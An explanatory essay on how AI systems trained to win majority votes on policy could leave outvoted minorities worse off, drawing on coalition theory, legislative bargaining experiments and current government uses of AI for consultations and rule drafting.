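# AI systems that optimize for majority approval, and the cost to outvoted minorities

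## What does it mean to train a system to win majority approval?

Under majority rule, among the most common ways for a group to settle a disagreement, each member has one vote and a proposal passes if more than half of the members vote for it. People have always written the proposals, but researchers have now built AI systems that write them too, for instance by setting tax rates in simulated economies. Governments have also begun to use AI to draft regulations and sort public comments on them. An old worry about majority rule is that 51 people in a hundred may vote for policies that benefit them and harm the other 49. If designers score an AI system by the votes its proposals win, this worry becomes partly an engineering question about which policies the system would propose and what would happen to the people whose votes are not needed to pass them.

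An optimizer is any procedure that searches among candidate answers for the ones that score highest on some measure. In machine learning, the measure is often a reward, a number that a program computes after each attempt the system makes. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the process repeats, perhaps millions of times. Anything the reward leaves out has no direct effect on these adjustments. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed may learn a route through flower beds, because damaging the flowers does not change its score.

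Choosing the reward is therefore a political act when the system's output is policy. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that training objectives can embed trade-offs between competing goals such as accuracy, fairness and cost, and that the people affected should help choose them. They use tools from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn conflicting preferences into one decision. They model a deployed AI system as a rule for doing this, and majority voting is one of many such rules.

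Real votes are slow and expensive to collect, so designers who need thousands of them can train their systems with simulated voters, which are models of how people behave and vote. *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar setup with simulated people but no voting. A language model proposes an economic policy, such as a set of tax rates. Simulated agents practise under that policy until their behaviour settles, in small game worlds where everyone does badly if each agent pursues only its own gain. A program then computes the policymaker's payoff and adds the policy and its result to the prompt for the next attempt. The proposals improve because the prompt holds a growing record of earlier attempts, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

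In work of this kind, the policymaker's payoff is usually the sum of all the agents' rewards. If designers replaced that sum with a count of yes votes and gave each agent a rule for voting, the same training loop would teach the policymaker to win votes. But it would learn to win the votes of modeled agents, and real people might vote differently.

The remaining terms describe the vote itself. The proposer is the person, party or AI system that chooses which policy is on the ballot. The quota is the number of yes votes a proposal needs to pass, and the fallback is what each person gets if the proposal fails, usually the status quo. The fallback matters because voters compare the proposal with it, rather than with a much better policy that nobody put on the ballot.

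### Nine citizens with ten coins each

In a simple example, nine citizens have 10 coins each and decide by simple majority, so a policy needs five votes to pass. Each citizen votes for whichever option leaves him with more coins. The proposer chooses between two policies. The five-way split takes all the coins of four citizens and shares them among the other five. The common project, such as a bridge or a well, creates 18 new coins and shares them equally among all nine.

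| Policy | Each of the five gets | Each of the four gets | Total | Vote against the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 10 | 10 | 90 | |
| Five-way split | 18 | 0 | 90 | wins 5 to 4 |
| Common project | 12 | 12 | 108 | wins 9 to 0 |

Both policies beat the fallback, the project unanimously. In a vote between the two, however, the split wins 5 to 4. Five citizens vote for the split because it gives them 18 coins each, compared with 12 under the project. The other four would get nothing from the split, so they vote for the project. Compared with the project, the split gives the five winners 30 more coins in total and the four losers 48 fewer.

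This result follows because a majority vote counts how many people prefer a policy and doesn't measure welfare. If the four had lost only one coin each, leaving them with 9 each and the five with 10.8 each, the policy would still have beaten the fallback 5 to 4, just as it does when the four lose everything. The total number of coins doesn't affect the outcome either. A policy that gives five citizens 11 coins each and the rest nothing passes, even though it destroys 35 of the 90 coins. A policy that raises the total to 165 by giving four citizens 30 coins each and the other five 9 each fails.

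There is a case for counting votes without weighing how strongly people feel, because strength of feeling is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate. When each person has one vote between two options, nobody gains by overstating a loss. But elections usually take place alongside courts, a press, the prospect of another election and voters with some concern for their neighbours, whereas a training loop contains only what its designers put in.

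Suppose the proposer is an AI system trained with a win reward, a training signal that gives a fixed amount if the proposal passes and nothing otherwise. If the alternative on the ballot is the fallback, the split and the project earn the same reward, so other features of the training will decide whether the system proposes to take the four's coins. If the alternative is the project, only the split earns the reward, so the system must propose taking their coins to win.

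The sum of payoffs that Gasztowtt and colleagues describe is higher for the project in both cases, 108 against 90. But a reward based on that sum would not guarantee the four anything, because a policy that gave five citizens 30 coins each and the rest nothing would score higher than the project.

### Outvoted and legally protected minorities

The four citizens who end up with nothing are an outvoted minority, meaning the people on the losing side of a vote, whether or not they belong to a legally protected group. Lawyers often use "minority" more narrowly, for a group that the law identifies by a trait such as race, religion or disability and protects regardless of how any particular vote goes. Some of the worst abuses of majority rule happen when the outvoted group is also a minority in this legal sense. In the example, though, the four differ from the other citizens only in that the proposer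 left them out, and there are 126 ways to pick five winners from nine citizens. Similarly, a new flight path over one suburb can create an outvoted minority of householders whom no equality law mentions.

The distinction affects what testers look for. Britain's Department for Transport checked whether its AI tool for sorting consultation responses was systematically less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics (*AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, December 2025). That is a sensible test for one kind of bias, but it would not necessarily catch a tool that misread the householders under the flight path.

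### Two claims to test

The worry about vote-seeking AI combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that such systems build bare majorities, choosing a proposal that passes with few votes to spare even when one with wide support is available. The five winners of the split form a minimal winning coalition, a group that wins but would lose if any member left. The second claim is that these systems make the losing side worse off than it would be under the fallback.

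The size of a majority doesn't determine whether the outvoted minority loses anything it had. Suppose nine citizens start with 10 coins each, and the proposer builds the common project but splits its whole gain of 18 coins among five of them. Those five end with 13.6 coins each, and their votes carry the proposal. The other four stay at 10, so they miss out on a share of the gain but lose nothing they had. Now suppose a policy takes 8 coins from one citizen and gives one coin to each of the other eight. It passes 8 to 1, far more than a bare majority, and leaves the outvoted citizen with only 2 coins.

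A narrow margin does not show that a proposal won at the losers' expense, and a proposer who wins by a landslide may still have sacrificed some people. Testing whether a proposal won at the losers' expense requires the vote count and some idea of which other proposals could have passed, while testing whether anyone was sacrificed requires knowing what happened to the people who voted no.

### How governments use AI to make policy now

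Governments increasingly use AI in policymaking, but most of these uses are more mundane than proposing policies. Britain's Consult is a tool for analysing the public's replies to government consultations. *Consult*, an official record published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and dated May 2025, describes a chain of prompts to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. One step labels each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. Later steps list topics, merge duplicates, remove wording that takes a side, and match replies to topics. Civil servants review the output and can change it. According to DSIT, the tool "does not make any policy decisions".

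Consult was still in early development then. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. It also reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. Matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one, so the F1 score, a standard measure that penalises both missed themes and wrongly assigned ones, is a fairer comparison. Consult still did well on it, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups. The tool has now supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments, according to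 the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, and the government plans to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing.

A consultation can become something like a head count, even though it is not a vote and respondents choose themselves. DSIT's case study, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, calls the overall ranking of themes "the key driver of policy recommendations". If officials rank themes by how many people raised them, a grave problem for a handful of respondents ends up near the bottom. Officials can correct for this, and in the water review the team also read stakeholders' responses by hand. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes the opposite problem in a separate British tool for local planning. Some of the tool's thematic reports at first did not distinguish between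 the volume of responses on different issues, so the team adjusted it. The tool does not weight views, so planners have to do that themselves.

In the United States, AI is also starting to be used for drafting. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*, part of its strategy for fiscal years 2026 and 2027, includes "AI-assisted rulemaking" and a system to categorise and synthesise public comments. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write proposed rules with Google's Gemini and, according to a staffer, had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. At a demonstration, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, but one attendee recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reported that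 congressional staff use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills, and that the lawyers who have to repair the results described similar problems.

The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a system that would link laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects on people and the economy, and regularly suggest amendments. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* gives a target of up to 70% faster lawmaking. The government also plans to simulate the impact of regulations before issuing them, and human legislators would approve the final text, according to the UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). A system that suggests laws and tests them in simulation has most of the parts of the training loop above.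 However, the announcements describe a plan rather than a working system, and they do not name a score for it to maximise.

None of these governments describes a deployed system whose training reward is votes. As of May 2025, DSIT's team had written and refined prompts for Consult but had done no further training of the model. The American and Emirati documents describe drafting, sorting comments and forecasting effects, but don't mention votes as a training target. Political campaigns, consultancies or other governments may use such systems without having a reason to disclose them. The general-purpose language models inside these tools are typically trained on people's preferences, but those preferences are between answers to a prompt, not between policies. Researchers have trained a system on votes in the laboratory, in the Democratic AI experiment, where people played an investment game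 for money and voted on the system's rules for sharing it out.

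## Why would a proposer who needs a majority pay only a bare majority?

In the nine-citizen example, splitting the coins five ways gives each winner 18. Adding a sixth winner would have cut each share to 15 without making the policy more certain to pass, because five votes were already enough. William Riker, an American political scientist, generalized this reasoning in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His size principle holds that, under certain conditions, only minimal winning coalitions form.

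The principle assumes that the stakes are zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses, and that everyone is rational and has perfect information. It also assumes that members can make side payments, passing gains to one another to buy support. Under these strict conditions, each person who joins the winning side leaves the winners with one fewer person to take from and one more to share with. The common project breaks the zero-sum condition because it creates 18 new coins, so the principle gives no reason to exclude anyone from the project itself.

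Perfect information is also rare in politics. In Riker's looser version, meant for real politics, people build coalitions as large as they believe they need, which leaves room for a safety margin. Eric Browne pointed out in 1971 that a party leader who cannot count on every member's vote has reason to recruit more than the minimum.

Anthony Downs had assumed that politicians try to get as many votes as possible. Riker disagreed, arguing that they try to win, and that attracting votes takes money, promises or shares of power. Once a politician has enough votes to win, attracting another supporter means giving up more of these for a vote the politician doesn't need. Engineers face the same question when they decide whether to reward an AI system for winning or for every additional vote.

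The principle can exclude the largest group. Suppose a parliament of 100 seats has one party with 40, another with 26, a third with 25 and two small ones with 5 and 4. Any two of the three bigger parties can govern together. If partners divide power in proportion to their seats, the party with 26 gets 39% of the power in a government with the largest party, but 51% in a government with the party that has 25. The party with 25 also gets a larger share by joining the party with 26 than by joining the largest party, so the two govern with 51 seats and leave the party with 40 in opposition.

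### What each vote costs

Riker's principle predicts the size of the winning side but is much less informative about how the winners divide their gains. In 1989 the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn published a bargaining model that predicts exact shares, and most experiments on the subject have used it since.

In the model, n members, where n is odd, must divide one unit of money. A member chosen at random, with equal probability, proposes a division, and the members vote on it immediately. If a majority accepts, the game ends. If the proposal fails, the money shrinks and the process repeats with another random choice of proposer. The discount factor, δ, is the fraction of the money's value that remains after each failed proposal. If δ is 1, delay does not reduce the money, and if δ is 0.8, each failure reduces what remains by a fifth.

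The solution takes three steps.

1. Let v be the amount a member can expect on average at the start of a round, before chance has picked the proposer. A member who helps to vote down a proposal can expect v from the next round, which is worth only δv now because of the delay. He therefore accepts any offer of at least δv and rejects anything lower.
2. The proposer already has her own vote and needs (n−1)/2 more. Her cheapest course is to offer exactly δv to that many members and zero to everyone else. Any extra coin would come out of her own share and would not change the result. She keeps 1 − δv(n−1)/2.
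3. Since this proposal passes immediately, the members divide the whole unit between them. They were all in the same position before the draw, so each could expect an equal part of it, and v must be 1/n.

Putting 1/n in place of v, each partner gets δ/n and the proposer keeps 1 − δ(n−1)/(2n).

| Members | δ | Proposer keeps | Each partner gets | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
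| 5 | 0.8 | 17/25 | 4/25 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 4 |

In the group of nine, a partner accepts 1/9 while the proposer keeps 5/9 because he could expect no more by refusing. If he refused, he would have one chance in nine of becoming the proposer and keeping 5/9, four chances in nine of getting 1/9 as somebody's partner, and four chances in nine of getting nothing. These average out to exactly 1/9. He accepts such a small share because he risks being excluded next time.

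The same reasoning works for any quota. Marina Agranov's survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020) gives the general form, in which a proposer who needs q votes pays δ/n to q − 1 others and nothing to the rest. With nine members, no discounting (δ = 1) and a quota of seven, the proposer keeps a third and excludes two people. If the quota is nine, everyone gets 1/9, so the proposer has no advantage.

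The result assumes that members ignore the past, so nobody rewards or punishes anyone for an earlier proposal. Without that assumption, if members are numerous and patient enough, they could rationally settle on any division, including an equal one, because each could expect punishment for departing from it. Theorists have mostly kept the assumption, partly because it gives a definite prediction and partly because strategies without memory are simpler.

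The model supports the claim about bare majorities, but not the claim that losers end up below the fallback, because everyone in it starts with nothing. The proposer leaves people out because she keeps whatever she does not pay them. An AI system rewarded only for winning does not keep what it withholds, so it lacks that reason to exclude them.

### Reasons to pay for more votes than necessary

Some legislatures share benefits much more widely than Riker's principle suggests. Barry Weingast's 1979 explanation is that legislators who do not know whether they will be in the next winning coalition may all prefer a norm of including everybody. Political scientists call this universalism.

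In an example with nine districts, each wants a local project that costs 9 coins and is worth 12 to that district alone. All nine share the cost of every project equally. If a bare majority builds only its own five projects, every district pays 5 coins. Each of the five winners then has a net gain of 7, while each of the other four loses 5 and ends up below the fallback. A legislator with a five-in-nine chance of being a winner can expect an average net gain of about 1.7 coins. If the legislature builds all nine projects, every district gains 3 for certain, so each legislator has good reason to support a norm of building them all.

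The argument works only if the projects are worth more than they cost and legislators are unsure who will win. If each project were worth only 8 coins, building all nine would leave every district one coin worse off. If the same five districts always vote together, they form a bloc majority, a group with shared interests that makes up more than half of the voters by itself. They can then collect 7 coins each every time and have no reason to settle for 3. An AI proposer isn't a district, so it can't end up among the losing four, and any pressure for universalism would have to come from the voters.

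In 1996, Tim Groseclose and James Snyder found a different reason for large coalitions that doesn't depend on a norm of fairness. In their model, somebody pays legislators to support a bill, and an opponent then tries to defeat it by paying some of them to switch sides. A bare majority is fragile because the opponent has to win over only one member.

Suppose nine legislators don't care about a bill, five votes pass it, and an opponent will spend up to 60 coins to defeat it. With five supporters, the bill's sponsor must pay each of them 60, or the opponent can outbid her for one. With six supporters, the opponent has to win over two, so 30 coins each is enough to hold them. As the coalition grows, the payment per supporter falls fast enough that the total falls too.

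| Supporters paid | Defections needed to defeat the bill | Payment to each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60 | 300 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 180 |
| 7 | 3 | 20 | 140 |
| 8 | 4 | 15 | 120 |
| 9 | 5 | 12 | 108 |

Paying all nine is the cheapest option here. If some of them already disliked the bill, the sponsor would have to pay extra for their votes and might stop at seven or eight. If no opponent had money to spend, she could buy five votes for almost nothing and, as Riker argued, would have no reason to buy more.

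Real governments and bills come in all these sizes. Kaare Strøm, in *Minority Government and Majority Rule* (1990), counted about a third of the governments in postwar parliamentary democracies as minority governments, which hold fewer than half the seats and look for votes bill by bill. Other governments have included parties they did not need for a majority. In the United States, the 2005 highway act contained more than 6,000 projects for particular places and passed the House by 412 to 8 and the Senate by 91 to 4, which looks like universalism. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. It's hard to test any of the theories on such votes because parties, ideology, presidents and the next election all affect them at once. Laboratory experiments help because researchers can change one rule and leave the rest alone.

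### What people do in the laboratory

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, had groups of five students divide $25, which shrank by a fifth after each failed round. The students played fifteen times under new identification numbers, so nobody could build a reputation. Baron and Ferejohn's formula predicts $17 for the proposer, $4 for each of two partners and nothing for the other two.

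Some groups played under a closed rule, which put each proposal straight to a vote. In the first two games, near-equal splits were common, and only 11% of proposals left the two worst-off players with $2 or less between them. By the last two games, the students had learned that they could give two people nothing and still win, and the figure had risen to 73%.

Proposers never came close to taking $17, however. They kept roughly $9 to $10 on average in the last five games, because their partners demanded more than the theory predicted. Voters rejected every offer below $4 and accepted nearly every offer of at least $5, which is an equal share of the $25. The amount the two worst-off players got had no statistically significant effect on anyone else's vote. So the students cared mostly about fairness to themselves, which protected the proposers' partners but didn't help the players left out.

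A later, longer version of the experiment had 25 games and a sixth participant, a graduate student who followed a computer algorithm that always gave two players zero. In the last three games, 76% of the students' own proposals gave two players nothing, compared with 42% at the end of the shorter version. Equal splits had nearly disappeared by the thirteenth game. But when the algorithm offered partners about $4, as the theory predicts, all of them voted no. It isn't clear how much of the change came from the algorithm's example and how much from extra practice.

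Other groups played under an open rule, which let another randomly chosen player either send the proposal to a vote or offer an amendment to it. Players who had been offered less than $4 chose to amend all 35 times. Leaving two people out therefore carried a large risk of delay, and proposers responded by including more people. In the last five games, only 4% of proposals left two players with next to nothing, against 65% under the closed rule. The typical proposer kept only $6 to $7. Near-equal splits earned open-rule proposers $6.14 on average, while excluding two players would have earned them about $5 at the shares they were asking for. The model clearly failed here, since it had predicted bare majorities under the open rule too, and the players it predicted would get nothing did better than that.

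Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled data from all majority-rule experiments with the Baron–Ferejohn model through 2018, concentrating on the closed rule. Minimal winning coalitions were the most common outcome, and appear to have made up about 60% of both first-round and accepted proposals. Most groups agreed without delay. Outcomes moved closer to the theory when players had more experience and when they could talk to one another. But the data gave little support to the exact share predicted for the proposer, and players responded to what had happened in earlier rounds. They punished people whose proposals had failed and those who had voted for those proposals, which may discourage greedy proposals.

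Talking made things worse for the excluded because, under majority rule, most messages were private and players used them to tell the proposer how little they would accept, according to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*. The proposer could then pick the partners who would accept the least. Baranski and Kagel found that in about 29% of cases proposers asked for the lowest acceptable offers, which made voters compete for a place. When a proposal needed everyone's consent, players mostly sent public messages about fairness and equality, and the results became more equal. A proposer who practises against simulated voters would be in much the same position as one who has heard all the private bids, if the lowest offer each simulated voter will accept is fixed and discoverable.

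In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) removed the model's strict turn-taking to test whether it pushes people into bare majorities. Three players could propose divisions of the money or accept each other's at any moment, and the money shrank by 10% every ten seconds. When two players were enough for a deal, most games still ended with two of them sharing everything. But the proposer's advantage disappeared, and the player who had proposed the final deal tended to get less than their partner. Excluding the third player therefore seems to be a more robust result than the proposer's large share.

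Whether a proposer pays only a bare majority also depends on what the budget can buy. In one experiment that Agranov's survey describes, proposers could spend the budget on a public good, which benefits everyone, or on private payments. Proposers put nearly everything into the public good when members valued it highly enough, but when private payments were worth much more, bare majorities shared them out. Overall, groups spent more on the public good than the theory predicted. This is encouraging for something like the common project, at least when the proposer also benefits from it.

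### Dividing a loss

In all of these games, the worst outcome is getting nothing. But governments also have to decide who bears losses, for instance when they close hospitals or choose a site for a waste dump, and a proposer can then leave people with less than they started with. Kim and Lim (2024), in *Multilateral bargaining over the division of losses*, studied this using a version of the Baron–Ferejohn game in which players divide a loss instead of a gain.

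The 271 students in Hong Kong each received 400 tokens, worth about $26, and each group had to divide a loss of 50 tokens per member. A group of five therefore had to divide a loss of 250 tokens. If the group voted a proposal down, the total loss grew by 20%, to 300. By the same reasoning as before, a player could expect to lose 60 tokens in the next round, a fifth of 300, and so should accept any loss up to 60 now.

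A proposer who divides a gain keeps whatever she doesn't pay out, but when she divides a loss, the best she can do is avoid it completely. The theory therefore allows many ways of dividing the 250-token loss among the other four. She could assign them nearly equal losses of 60, 60, 65 and 65, or assign zero to three of them and 250 to the fourth. Both proposals pass and leave her with all 400 of her tokens.

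In the last five periods under majority rule, 62% of the students' proposals that passed in groups of five put almost the entire loss on one person, and another 27% put it on two. In groups of three, one person usually bore nearly all of it. Proposers themselves took about 2% of the loss in groups of five and less than 1% in groups of three. A person who had to pay 250 tokens lost more than four times what he could have expected to lose if the proposal had failed, and he could not stop it from passing.

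In groups of five, nearly 80% of members voted yes, about one more vote per group than the three needed. This broad agreement was among the members who bore none of the loss. Kim and Lim suggest that a proposer who is unsure how others will vote may want a spare vote in case somebody makes a mistake, and she can get one by putting the whole loss on a single person. Caution about losing also enlarges coalitions in Browne's argument about party discipline. Here, it makes the minority smaller and its loss heavier.

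Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because proposals became more unequal as the game went on, and neither the players' attitudes to risk nor their grasp of the rules made a significant difference. Changing the quota did make a difference. When all members had to agree, proposers took on more of the loss than the theory predicted, though still less than they gave to others. Groups sometimes needed more than one round to agree, but by the end they averaged fewer than one and a half rounds.

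Voters' fear of being the one who pays can also help a proposer. Christiansen, Jhunjhunwala and Kagel (2017), in *Gains versus Costs in Legislative Bargaining*, compared dividing benefits with dividing costs in games that should have had the same outcome. In their first sessions, proposers did better when dividing costs. Voters said in questionnaires that they worried most about being left out of the coalition, because they would then have to make the maximum payment and lose everything they had been given. That fear gives a voter a strong reason to accept a mediocre offer. It doesn't always lead to faster agreement, since Christiansen and Kagel (2019), in *Reference Point Effects in Legislative Bargaining*, found that groups took longer to agree on cuts than on equivalent increases.

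It matters who chooses which people are exempt from paying. In *Exempting agents from any burden sharing*, Gaertner and Li (2025) had groups of four people with unequal starting amounts agree unanimously on how to cover a loss, and focused on proposals to exempt the poorest one or two. Under unanimity, everyone who will pay for an exemption must consent to it. In Kim and Lim's majority games, proposers traded exemptions for votes, and the person who paid for the exemptions did not have to consent.

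These results may not apply directly to politics. The players were anonymous students who would not have to face one another afterwards, and the sums were small. Kim and Lim's theory also assumes that one person can bear any loss, which is false for many real burdens. For example, no single country could make all of the world's emission cuts. The experimenters had given the players the tokens they stood to lose, whereas people usually feel they have earned their income and homes.

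That last difference may be large. In Merkel and Vanberg's *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, players earned their group's money by answering quiz questions and then divided it. Under unanimity, every proposal fell between equal shares and shares proportional to the points each player had earned. The researchers expected majority rule to break this pattern, but the pattern largely held, even though a majority could have taken everything. Simulated voters whose choices depend only on their own coins would not show the same restraint.

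## Which training rewards make a system drop the outvoted?

So far, the nine simulated citizens have followed a strict rule in which even a tiny difference in coins decides a vote. An extra coin therefore either flips a citizen's vote or changes nothing, which gives a training algorithm little information about how to improve a proposal. Real people are also less predictable, because they vote out of habit or party loyalty, misread the ballot, or care about something other than money.

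A common remedy gives each voter a probability of voting yes:

p = σ((payoff − alternative)/s)

The payoff is what the voter gets if the proposal passes, and the alternative is what he gets otherwise. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when x is zero. The larger the noise, s, the less votes depend on the coins at stake. A voter who stands to gain 2 coins votes yes 88% of the time if s is 1, but only 58% of the time if s is 6. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used a logistic rule for their simulated voters and trained their system to maximize the sum of the votes, which is a vote-share reward.

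### What one more coin is worth

If the proposer gives a voter slightly more, the voter's chance of voting yes rises by p(1 − p)/s per coin, the slope of the curve at that voter's position. The expected number of yes votes is the sum of all the voters' probabilities, so under a vote-share reward the value of a coin is proportional to the slope for whoever receives it.

The slope is 0.25/s for an undecided voter (p = 0.5), but only 0.0196/s for someone who will almost certainly vote no (p = 0.02) or yes (p = 0.98). The undecided voter therefore counts about 13 times as much as either of the others, and the proposer has little reason to give more to people whose votes are almost certain. In this formula, though, the supporters are almost certain to vote yes because the proposal already gives them a lot.

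The slope also shrinks as the proposer takes coins away. Suppose s is 1 and a voter would be indifferent if he kept all 10 of his coins. Taking 2 of them lowers his chance of voting yes from 50% to 12%, and taking the other 8 lowers it only from 12% to nearly zero. So once a voter is likely to vote no, the proposer loses little support by taking the rest of that voter's coins.

Under a win reward, a coin matters only if the vote it buys is decisive. Set one citizen's vote aside and count the other eight. If at least five of them say yes, the proposal passes without him, and if exactly four do, his vote settles it:

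chance of passing = P(at least 5 others say yes) + p × P(exactly 4 others say yes)

Only p depends on his coins, so a coin is worth the slope times the chance that the others split 4–4. *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1987) derived this for two competing parties, and *Generic difference of expected vote share and probability of victory maximization* (Patty, 2007) proved a version for any number of candidates. Both assume that votes are independent of one another.

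The extra factor can be large. In a vote between the five-way split and the common project, with s at 1, giving one more coin to one of the five winners gains about 400 times as many votes as giving it to one of the four losers. Each winner's vote is also about 80 times as likely to be decisive, because the split passes only if all five vote for it. Under a win reward, one more coin is therefore worth more than 30,000 times as much when it goes to a winner as when it goes to a loser.

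But this factor doesn't always work against the losers. At s = 6 the split is more likely to fail than to pass, and each of the four is slightly more likely to be decisive than each of the five (34% against 32%). Lindbeck and Weibull's explanation is that removing a supporter of the more popular side leaves the remaining voters closer to a tie, so a proposer who is behind has some reason to consider the people voting no.

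### How noise reverses the choice

The split gives five citizens 6 more coins than the project would and the other four 12 fewer. If the alternative on the ballot is the project, a proposer can offer either the split or the project. Offering the project leaves every citizen indifferent and equally likely to vote for either proposal.

| Noise, s | Expected yes votes: split | Expected yes votes: project | Chance of passing: split | Chance of passing: project |
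|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.99 | 4.50 | 99% | 50% |
| 3 | 4.48 | 4.50 | 56% | 50% |
| 6 | 4.13 | 4.50 | 38% | 50% |

At s = 1, the votes show who gains and who loses but almost nothing about how much, and the split does better than the project on both measures. At s = 6, each winner votes yes with probability 0.73 and each loser with probability 0.12. The losers' probability is now further from one half than the winners' because each loser loses more than each winner gains, and the project does better than the split.

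As s rises, a system trained on vote share would switch from offering the split to offering the project at about s = 2.9, while one trained to win would switch at about s = 3.4. At s = 3, all five winners vote for the split a little over half the time, and their five votes are enough to pass it. When some of them desert, the total can fall well below five. This lowers the average vote share, but a system trained to win loses no more reward for a wide defeat than for a narrow one.

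Patty shows that, in a precise mathematical sense, a platform that maximizes expected vote share almost never also maximizes the chance of victory. Patty's earlier *Plurality and Probability of Victory* describes an exception, an election in which all the voters look identical to the candidates. It is therefore generally a mistake to train a system on vote share because votes are easier to measure and assume that it will behave like one trained to win, although the difference may be small.

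If the alternative is the fallback, the difference is large. With s at 1, the project gets an average of 7.93 votes and the split 5.00, so a vote-share reward strongly favours the project. A win reward treats the two almost equally, even though the project helps everyone and the split ruins four people. It scores the split slightly higher, because the split has a 99.83% chance of passing and the project 99.80%.

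### When chasing votes maximizes welfare

With a lot of noise, every voter is near the middle of the curve, where it is almost a straight line. Each voter's probability of voting yes is then close to 1/2 + gain/(4s), and the expected number of yes votes is close to 4.5 plus the total gain divided by 4s. The vote count therefore becomes a noisy measure of the voters' total gain. The split gives voters 18 fewer coins in total than the project, so at s = 60 its expected vote count is about 4.43.

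Lindbeck and Weibull found a more general version of this result, which doesn't need so much noise. In their model two parties promise taxes and transfers that must balance, and each tries to maximize its expected lead in votes. The parties know how much people value income but are unsure about their other political preferences. Each party gains by moving money towards whoever returns the most votes per coin, and it stops when the last coin returns the same number everywhere. At that point, for every voter,

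(value of one more coin to the voter) × (responsiveness of his vote) = the same constant

Here a voter's responsiveness means how much an extra unit of benefit raises a party's chance of winning his vote when both parties promise the same thing. They do so in equilibrium, since otherwise at least one of them could improve its offer. If all voters are equally responsive, one more coin must be worth the same to everyone. That is the condition for maximizing the sum of people's welfare, so two parties that care only about votes choose the same income distribution as a utilitarian planner would.

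This depends on the uncertainty. If the parties knew every vote in advance, either could beat any promise by taking a little from one person and sharing it among all the rest, winning every vote but one. The other party could then do the same, and the process would never settle. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) gives a guarantee that also weakens as noise falls. For a majority vote between two options, with utility measured from 0 to 1 and a very large electorate, its bound implies that the expected total welfare is at least 46% of the best available when s is 1, but only 10% when s is 0.1.

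Maximizing total welfare can still leave some people with nothing. Suppose s is 1, there is no common project, and the proposer can only move the existing 90 coins. It takes everything from some citizens, divides those coins equally among the rest, and puts this to a vote against the fallback.

| Citizens who lose everything | Gain for each of the others | Expected yes votes | Chance of passing |
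|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.50 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.25 | 6.22 | 92% |
| 2 | 2.86 | 6.62 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 5.96 | 99.93% |
| 4 | 8 | 5.00 | 99.83% |

Every row averages 10 coins, so a reward based on average coins does not favor any of them. Among these policies, a vote-share reward is highest when two people lose everything, and a win reward is highest when three do. The policy with the highest win reward keeps six supporters, one more than it needs to win. Riker's looser version of the size principle allows this kind of safety margin. More noise doesn't remove the incentive to take from a minority here. At s = 6, taking everything from three people still earns 4.66 votes, compared with 4.5 for leaving everyone alone.

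Lindbeck and Weibull's voters escape this because a coin means more to a poor person than to a rich one. A standard way to express this is to let utility be the logarithm of a person's coins, so that doubling his money always adds the same amount. With s at 1 in these new units, the voting rule simplifies to

p = payoff/(payoff + alternative)

This curve gets flatter at every step, so giving a coin to the poorer of two people with the same fallback always adds more votes. Leaving everyone alone now earns 4.5 votes, and no other way of dividing the 90 coins earns more. Taking everything from one citizen and sharing it among the other eight, for example, earns 4.24. But if the noise falls to a quarter of that level, taking everything from two people earns 5.12 votes. Protecting the losers requires both diminishing returns to money and enough uncertainty about votes.

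### Unequal responsiveness

The parties' promises also stop maximizing total welfare if some people's votes respond less than others' to what they get. Suppose five of the nine citizens are uncommitted, and equally likely to vote for either party if the promises are equal. The other four are loyalists, some to each party, who would vote for their own side 98% of the time. With logarithmic utility, Lindbeck and Weibull's condition makes each person's coins proportional to their responsiveness, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for an uncommitted citizen and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for a loyalist. Both parties therefore promise each uncommitted citizen 16.9 coins and each loyalist 1.3, a ratio of about 13 to 1.

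That is close to the five-way split, but here the four lose out because their votes are hard to move. They need not be on the losing side of the election, and neither party was trying to build a bare majority. Lindbeck and Weibull point out that if the poor lean towards one party and the rich towards the other, both parties favour people in the middle, who can end up with the highest incomes of all. If the parties aim to win instead and one is more popular, its partisans do better than they would if the parties competed for vote share, which Lindbeck and Weibull describe as favouring a narrower part of the electorate.

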